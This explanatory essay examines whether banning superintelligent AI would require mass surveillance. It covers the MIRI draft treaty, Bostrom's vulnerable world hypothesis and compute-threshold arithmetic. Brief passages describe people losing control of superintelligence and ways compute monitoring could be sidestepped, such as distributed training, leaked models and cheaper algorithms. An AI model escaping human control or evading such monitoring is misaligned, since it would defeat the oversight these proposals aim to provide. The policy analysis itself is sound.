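# Would enforcing a ban on superintelligent AI require global surveillance and centralized power?

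## What is the objection, and what kind of ban is it aimed at?

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No company has built it, though several leading ones say they are trying to. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want an international ban because they think people could lose control of such a system and everyone might die as a result. An AI prohibition, or ban, is a binding international rule against developing superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Many critics grant that superintelligence could be dangerous but object to how a ban would be enforced. They argue that it would work only if somebody monitored every large computer and every AI researcher in the world, and that this would give whoever did it dangerous and perhaps permanent power.

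How much surveillance a ban would need depends on how companies make AI. A company first trains a model by running it over huge quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer users or do work is called inference. Both happen mostly on AI chips, the expensive, specialized processors that fill data centers and differ from the chips in phones and laptops. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. About 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian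 non-profit that wants a ban. Most enforcement proposals start with the hardware because inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP, while nobody can measure intelligence from outside a building.

### Who wants a ban

The best-known demand for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, organized in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 32,000 people signed within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as different as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. The Statement contains no enforcement mechanism. Its defenders considered this a virtue because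 people can agree on a goal before they agree on how to enforce it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the omission was the whole problem, because any working version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign.

MIRI holds that building superhuman AI with present methods, anywhere, would most likely lead to catastrophe. The London-based campaign group ControlAI proposes on the home page of its *Superintelligent AI* to prevent extinction by "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the group's head, Miotti (2026), urged governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot".

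Legislators in two countries have turned the demand into bills. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the prohibition could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) listed employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters, but described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction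 risk'* (Stan, 2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 2025 Statement sets a higher bar, defining it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The difference matters to the objection because more of the world's computers can produce a weaker system, so a ban that covers weaker systems requires watching more computers.

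In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and such private members' bills very rarely become law. The opening lines of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* list "to establish monitoring and control powers" among its aims, wording that critics of a ban could cite. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and pursue an international agreement. The government declined, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It did not rule out narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

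### The slowdown that company leaders backed

The heads of the AI companies have endorsed something much weaker than a ban. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their most advanced models. According to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed within nine hours. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan needs governments, because Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to help the leading companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

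*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei listed several possible agreements that would include China, from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei put a general slowdown of AI development, "or even 'pause'", last. Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid.

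President Donald Trump has opposed even this much. At the United Nations in September, he again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The first remark is a short version of the objection, and he made it when no government had proposed a global enforcement body.

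### Two detailed proposals

The fullest draft of a ban is the MIRI agreement, which the institute's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Signatories could neither develop superintelligence nor let anyone in their jurisdiction work toward it. They would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP and monitor somewhat smaller ones. They would also move all but small clusters of AI chips into facilities open to inspection, track the factories that make the chips, and restrict research that could make superintelligence cheaper to train. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously, and a new Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections. If there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks.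 A signatory could withdraw with twelve months' notice. MIRI offers the text as an example and expects governments to reach anything like it only in stages.

Plan A is a managed slowdown that aims to reach superintelligence later and more safely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a scenario titled *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI development and data center construction continue in the meantime. Much of the slowdown is in algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a company train a model of given ability with less computing. The group also sketched a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one reader on the forum LessWrong described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.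 Plan A slows AI development without halting it, but it still depends on verification (the methods by which each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement), so a critic who fears inspectors has reason to examine it closely.

### The objection, step by step

Critics seldom write the argument out in full. Put as a chain, it has five premises:

1. A ban must be global, because any country outside it could build superintelligence alone.
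2. A global ban must catch every violator, because a single success defeats it.
3. Catching every violator means watching computers and the people who use them.
4. Watching and punishing on that scale need a body with power to compel companies, citizens and governments.
5. Those who hold such power will abuse it, or no one will ever be able to take it away from them.

If all five hold, a ban replaces the danger of superintelligence with the danger of tyranny, and its supporters have to show that the exchange is worth making.

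The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave an influential short version of the objection in 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI. Belrose opposed a pause for two reasons, which together form a dilemma. The first was that the world would probably never agree on one. A pause in only some countries would push research underground or abroad, and enforcement would get harder each year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. The second was that even if every country agreed, the global government needed to enforce the ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny", which Belrose counted as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Belrose did not argue for the second reason, citing lack of time, and referred readers to essays by Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope. Supporters of a ban dispute the claim that enforcement needs a global government.

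In *AI doomers will doom us*, the software engineer Haldar does supply the intermediate steps from a ban to an "all-seeing police state". Haldar was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Haldar argues that someone would have to look into every data center and make chip manufacturers build processors that report forbidden training runs. Since a determined group might train on ordinary processors, the policing would spread to all computation, and encryption would have to be eliminated. Inspectors would then need to watch chip factories and heavy electricity use. Haldar also expects that the same authority, once established, would forbid other technologies.

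Almost every step in this argument rests on what somebody might conceivably do. People can train AI on ordinary processors, but that doesn't mean they could train superintelligence on them, and policing all computation would be justified only if they could. Haldar also calls the world's handling of nuclear weapons a success, but that success relied partly on international inspectors, and MIRI models its draft on the same nuclear treaties.

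### Three different fears

The objection combines three harms that can occur separately. The first is loss of privacy, which is mostly what Haldar describes. The second is concentration of power, where a few people or governments gain control over everyone else, with or without surveillance. The third is permanence, which is what Belrose fears. Its worst case is usually called totalitarian lock-in, a repressive order so stable that no one can reverse it.

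The first two can arise separately. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked Amodei's plan because "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and the speed limit for everyone, with a waiver from antitrust law, as Huamani and Chan reported. His complaint involved neither privacy nor a ban. The MIRI agreement could likewise give two governments a commanding position while leaving ordinary computer users alone.

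How long a ban lasts is a separate question from how long its enforcers hold power. Sanders and Casar want a permanent prohibition, but Congress could repeal it like any other statute. The 2025 Statement's prohibition would end once its conditions were met, but the signatories do not say who would decide whether they had been met. A body that wanted to preserve itself might never accept that the scientific consensus was broad enough.

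Plan A's early critics mostly thought it was too weak. The longest complaint under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong was that researchers could still discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for advanced AI knowledge and criminal penalties for spreading it. One of the plan's writers replied that restrictions on speech would damage the public's ability to judge AI risks, but was open to a harder line if there were political will for it. This exchange supports the objection more than Haldar's essay does, because someone who fears superintelligence is asking for controls on people on the grounds that controls on data centers would not be enough.

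### Which premise each reply denies

Few supporters of a ban deny that it must eventually be global. Amodei applies the point even to a slowdown, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Sanders and Casar also want a worldwide ban eventually, but they would start at home, despite objections from some in the technology industry who want an international agreement first.

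The main reply disputes the middle step of the objection. If superintelligence requires a very large number of AI chips, a ban needs to catch only violators who can get them, and inspectors can look for buildings instead of watching individuals. On this view, a ban needs facility monitoring (inspection of factories, data centers and chips) but not population surveillance (routine watching of individuals, their devices or their communications). MIRI points out that most AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. MIRI's thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use. The reply depends on its assumption about chips, and MIRI itself expects better algorithms to reduce the amount of hardware needed. Its draft therefore restricts research too, and enforcing that could mean monitoring people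 as well as facilities.

Other supporters deny that enforcement requires a new body above governments. Countries already forbid dangerous products without a world authority, and under the MIRI agreement each signatory would police its own territory through a domestic agency. Critics can fairly answer that the agreement also provides for attacks on data centers in countries that never signed, so the lack of a world government would reassure those countries less than it would signatories. Supporters respond to the last premise, that such power will be abused or become permanent, by offering vetoes, periodic reviews and a right to withdraw.

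Two further replies accept the whole chain of reasoning but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. The first is that power would be even more concentrated without a ban, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence would have no rival. Sanders argues along similar lines that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The second is that a risk of tyranny, even a serious one, may be worth accepting to avoid a larger risk of extinction. Settling the argument about chips and data centers would not answer either reply.

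## Does Bostrom's vulnerable world argument call for mass surveillance?

Critics who think a ban must lead to mass surveillance can cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argued that humanity might one day invent something so destructive that only constant monitoring of everyone on Earth could prevent a catastrophe. His argument is conditional, though many readers took the paper as a proposal for a global police state. Bostrom links universal surveillance to technologies that almost anyone could use to kill millions, and he classifies a race to superintelligence as a different kind of problem.

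### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

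Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could have begged colleagues to keep quiet, but others would soon have had the same idea. The American government could have closed every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. After a few cities were destroyed, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, paid informants and perhaps executed people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic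 one, societies split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will sooner or later produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has first moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

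The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when countries think their vital security is at stake.
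- **Diverse motives.** People and governments want many different things. Most act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

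The easy bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. How easy is too easy depends on how much damage the weapon can do. If five semi-skilled people could make one bulky, low-yield nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen in the same time that kills billions from a single release, civilization probably would not last more than a few years.

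In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which striking first was safe. In the actual Cold War, each superpower knew the other could retaliate after an attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever fired first might have escaped largely unharmed, and mutual fear alone could have started a war.

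Type-2b covers damage that accumulates from the small actions of many people. For example, if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. Type-0 covers accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck, meaning that even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead. If they went ahead only because they feared a rival, Bostrom classifies the disaster as Type-2a.

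### Why he turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them far more effectively, or govern the world far more effectively.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He favors slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since it could make bombs easier to build and would do little to lower the price of electricity. This policy gives humanity more time, but it cannot solve the problem if defense is permanently harder than attack.

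Changing people's motives works badly against Type-1 threats because a handful of remaining fanatics may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Changing motives is more promising against Type-2a threats, which depend on the decisions of a few governments. The ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden.

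That leaves preventive policing within countries and global governance. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, and other countries would need some way to compel it.

Bostrom is looking for a general capacity that would work against almost any black ball, including unforeseen ones. For particular dangers he lists more limited measures, such as restricting access to materials and equipment, which he calls "a great way to mitigate some kinds of (gray-ball) threats". Such restrictions fail when the ingredients are already everywhere or when too much of the economy depends on them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to prevent one danger that they can already describe, so they don't have to accept his case for policing everything.

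### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which guards can see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer through the device or dispatch a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom gave the tag its Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways governments could use the system.

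Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. With around 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to roughly $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a threshold he thought falling prices might soon reach, not an estimate of what the equipment cost at the time.

A panopticon would take many years to build, but the warning before a Type-1 disaster might last only hours or days, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and keeping most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. As a safeguard, he suggests designing the system so that it operates only if several independent parties consent,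 and each party sees only the information it needs. He leaves open whether this is achievable in practice.

Bostrom also argues that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one from starting in a crisis. This is one of the weaker points in the paper, because it relies on well-intentioned people controlling the project for as long as the cameras exist. He concedes in a note that others could subvert the project or copy it without the safeguards.

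### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason (one that can be outweighed) to strengthen surveillance and global governance. He thinks this reason gets stronger roughly in step with how likely the hypothesis is to be correct, but he does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

Bostrom describes the dangers of surveillance and world government in the same paper. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people guarded and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology took hold in it, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would show a better way.

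Bostrom's critics have some excuse for missing the qualifications in his argument. The policy summary at the front of his paper states that a general defense against Type-1 inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He gives the dangers of such a system about a paragraph, explaining that they are already well known.

### Do enough people want to destroy the world?

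One objection is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction and that those who do are rarely competent enough to cause it. Bostrom replies that more than one person in a million may plausibly want it and be impossible to deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He adds that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the threat from small groups was growing. In November 2018, he responded on the blog Overcoming Bias to an early version of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writing that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly as saying that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by lethality per dollar,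 found the AK-47 and nuclear weapons about equal, and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams.

Past trends cannot rule out a black ball, which by definition would break them, but they do make it harder to justify building a panopticon before anyone has identified the invention it is meant to stop. Sandberg's remark about support teams also strengthens the case for monitoring facilities, because large teams with heavy equipment are much easier to find than lone attackers.

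Hanson's second complaint, which seems fair, is that Bostrom looked for overlooked benefits of stronger governance, and somebody should look equally hard for overlooked harms. Hanson also warned that policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios tend to go badly.

### Could people steer technology instead?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random and then tries to police the results. He would rather have researchers map in advance how technologies depend on one another, as the "tech trees" in strategy games do, so that they can find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail and doesn't need to monitor them all. He offers the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework, which already includes differential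 development.

The obvious drawback of such a map is that it would show malicious people where to look. For superintelligence, a map would also add less than Ćirković hopes. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and some of their own leaders say it is dangerous, so the difficulty is getting everyone to stop.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues instead for faster progress in all directions. Vaccines and protective equipment could counter an engineered pathogen without surveillance. If every black ball has such an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing more balls at a time improves the odds that the antidote comes out before the black ball or together with it. But the argument assumes that discovering an antidote is enough. Someone has to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so even if both were discovered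 on the same day, the pathogen could spread before enough people were vaccinated.

Tabarrok also thinks governments steer technology badly. If they banned laser enrichment, companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply but North Korea would not, leaving the technology to the people most likely to misuse it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI have to answer this objection, which is one reason they want inspections and penalties for countries that refuse to join.

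### Is the cure its own catastrophe?

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. States have committed many of the worst mass killings in history, often against their own people; the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A government charged with preventing every dangerous invention would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent, hold back any technology that might create rivals, and seek the most destructive weapons for itself. Tabarrok adds that building an AI that watches everyone and can summon armed police is a strange way to reduce risk. Bostrom also provides no mechanism to keep such a government loyal to its original purpose.

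Ćirković also suspects that mass surveillance would create more people who want to destroy civilization. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. More surveillance would radicalize more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković himself calls for further research. He accepts that in a sufficiently unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

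Bostrom can grant most of this, since he lists similar dangers himself. That leaves a comparison between two terrible outcomes, which depends on values as well as probabilities. Tabarrok accepts that a "more moderate increase in the policing of risky technologies" could reduce risk with few downsides, and gives the monitoring of nuclear weapons technology as an example. He is pessimistic about governments doing this well for AI, but he treats moderate policing and the panopticon as very different proposals. Supporters of a ban say theirs is the moderate kind.

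### Which type would superintelligence be?

In a note, Bostrom gives a race to superintelligence as a real-world case of Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. No developer wants a disaster, and each might stop if the others did. The company leaders who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 described their position similarly.

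The philosopher Toby Ord has also described something close to a first-strike problem. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks if the United States neared a technology that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to attack before the technology was finished.

Superintelligence could also be a Type-0 accident if every government and company examined the evidence, agreed that it was safe, and was wrong. Enforcement would then be irrelevant because nobody would have wanted a ban.

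The surveillance objection holds only if superintelligence is a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a small group could build it with equipment that many people own. This would be worse than easy nuclear weapons in one respect, because few people want to blow up a city, but many ordinary people would build a superintelligence in the hope of getting rich or curing a disease.

For Type-2a, Bostrom doubts that watching citizens would help much. Stronger social control may even have made past wars bloodier by helping states tax, conscript and propagandize, though he allows that surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. His remedy is global governance. In the first-strike case, that would mean ordering all countries to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carrying out inspections as intrusive as necessary. In theory, a single superpower could also solve the problem if it were dominant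 enough to impose a solution on everyone else.

Applied to superintelligence as it stands, Bostrom's reasoning supports the fear of concentrated power more than the fear of lost privacy. Someone has to be able to make the United States and China stop, and putting cameras in homes or tags around people's necks would not do that.

### Why a kitchen needs more policing than a data center

Bostrom says that whether preventive policing is feasible depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how observable it is, and whether police can distinguish it from things people should be free to do. The amount of surveillance required depends on similar factors, mainly how cheap the act is and how easily people can hide it.

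The cost of a weapon determines how many people could try to make one. If all 8,000 members of the apocalyptic residual tried to make one at home, and one success were enough to destroy civilization, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the weapon were so expensive that only 20 organizations could attempt it, police could miss about one in 190 with the same level of safety. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and both numbers of attempts are illustrative. A system for watching a few large organizations can therefore miss a larger share of attempts than the panopticon, which has to be nearly perfect.

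How much the police have to watch depends on how visible the dangerous act is. If people could make bombs in their kitchens, it would look from outside like making dinner, so the police would have to see into every kitchen. If the act requires thousands of rare chips in one place, the police can track who bought the chips, where they are and what large jobs they are running, and leave alone everybody who has none. Ord, discussing an agreement between the United States and China, similarly thinks people dismiss verification too quickly. He suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or matched reductions in computing power.

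Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the description of ordinary chip export control enforcement as a global totalitarian surveillance state. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he calls it "Obvious Nonsense" because many industries already live with similar rules. He is right about export controls, which restrict who may buy chips, but a ban would also restrict what owners may do with them.

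The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the distinction between kitchens and data centers. Bombs need scarce material, so no government had to search homes for the ingredients. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group was believed to have them. But that is a good result only if the world can live with nine nuclear powers. If a single superintelligence could be fatal, a ban with the same record would have failed. Its inspectors would therefore have to do better than nuclear inspectors have, particularly against governments.

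### When the distinction breaks down

The argument from rare chips holds only while building superintelligence requires a large, conspicuous quantity of them. That could change if training costs fell, or if developers found ways to split a training run among many small sites or to use the ordinary processors that are already everywhere. The chips would then be more like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example, and inspectors who wanted to catch every violator would have to look beyond data centers, toward offices and homes.

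A theft or leak could have a similar effect much faster. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but copying it takes very little, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training. If someone published a superintelligence, or a system that others could easily turn into one, the dangerous act would change from building it to running it. Monitoring facilities would then be much less useful, so a ban has to prevent the first success.

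The remaining weak point is knowledge. If the necessary hardware were already common and only an idea were missing, controlling hardware would come too late, and governments would, like Szilard, be trying to keep a secret that others will discover. Bostrom's concern about warning time would then apply in full, because a discovery that makes most chips unnecessary could appear in a single paper, whereas the number of chips in the world grows gradually and is easy to measure.

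### What Bostrom has said about pausing AI

Bostrom has since written directly about halting AI, with little enthusiasm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. Since they will all otherwise die of aging or something else, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting, and that the best time for a pause is usually a short period after the technology exists and before its full deployment. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or campaigning for one, could backfire. One, which he states in two sentences without a supporting argument, is that governments create a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and the future becomes more totalitarian.

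Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A leading company could use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no enforcement regime and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but leads are now only a few months long. A national moratorium carries more risk of militarization and of officials using AI to seize power, especially if it exempts national security work. An international prohibition with effective verification might avoid those dangers by covering everyone. But it could become permanent, because there would be nowhere left for development to continue, and its enforcement might eventually lead to "some sort of global totalitarian system". Bostrom thinks loose enforcement is also a problem, since work would carry on in secret programs and in the least cooperative countries.

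Bostrom is more favorable toward a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to verify that their biggest AI centers are idle. Such inspections would monitor facilities, and he doesn't mention surveillance of the public. He worries about an extreme case in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade hardware. He describes AI at that point as "ungovernable" and doesn't suggest using the panopticon to govern it.

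## Which computers would have to be watched?

The limited deal that Bostrom favors would put inspectors only in the biggest AI centers. The MIRI agreement covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exclude almost all private homes but include many machines small enough to fit in a university basement.

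Outsiders can monitor hardware more easily than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). That is plainly true of a data center the size of a small town, but it may not be true of every relevant chip if a small number of chips is enough to break the rules.

### How long would a forbidden training run take?

MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. The limit would be 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so MIRI thinks governments could prevent major modifications but not use.

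MIRI admits that all these figures are guesses. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so MIRI chose low numbers to leave a margin of safety. They are low enough that the ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025.

An H100 can in theory perform almost 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision MIRI uses for counting. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed in practice, so suppose that each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. One chip would need 29,000 days, and 29,000 chips would need one day. A run of 10^22 takes a hundredth as long. If the chips work together without losses, the times are roughly these:

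| H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP (reporting line) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

MIRI's estimates for 16 chips are shorter, about a week and two years, because it assumes the chips reach half their top speed and calculate at a lower precision, which is faster. Its assumptions are probably better for designing a rule, since someone breaking the rule would use the fastest settings available. Two years is still a long time to run an illegal project that produces a model weaker than ones people could download in 2025.

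At the other end of the table, a company with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit between weekly inspections, which is why MIRI wants continuous monitoring of large sites.

### A hobbyist, a university laboratory and a cloud company

A hobbyist with a gaming computer, or even a couple of H100s, would not have to register anything. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so someone who bought several might appear in a dealer's records. The limits on training would apply to everyone, regardless of what hardware they own, but someone with one H100 could train a single model for nine months without having to report it.

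The ban would affect university laboratories much more. Two servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 between them and would stay outside the rules, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rules. The university would then have to declare every chip. It would probably also have to move the servers off campus, because MIRI wants clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into a manageable number of secure sites. The university would still own the servers and could use them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented computers.

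The harder part for a laboratory would be getting permission to train. Its 24 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in 12 days, so an ambitious project would need approval in advance. Under the draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend in person, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and agree in writing. It is hard to imagine two governments staffing this for every university in the world. MIRI allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and in practice those exemptions would have to cover a lot of academic work.

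A cloud company, which rents out computers, could keep its buildings and chips and go on running existing models for customers if inspectors could secure the site. It would have to accept permanent monitoring and supply details for a register that its government would update every 90 days. It would also have to give inspectors 14 days' notice before moving any chip, and they would count a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction. These rules would be a burden, but a company with thousands of identical chips already has to track them.

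### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would first order owners to declare their clusters, then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Inspectors would visit sites where the two did not match. Foreign governments could check large sites using satellite pictures and data on electricity use, without relying on the host country's honesty.

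MIRI expects inspectors to start with the largest clusters. They would reach every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, which is possible only if intelligence agencies have already located them. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest, between 16 and 100, could take two years. This schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find, register and consolidate every covered cluster. The schedule looks more realistic than the deadline, so a government that missed the deadline by a year and a half might be having trouble with small clusters rather than cheating.

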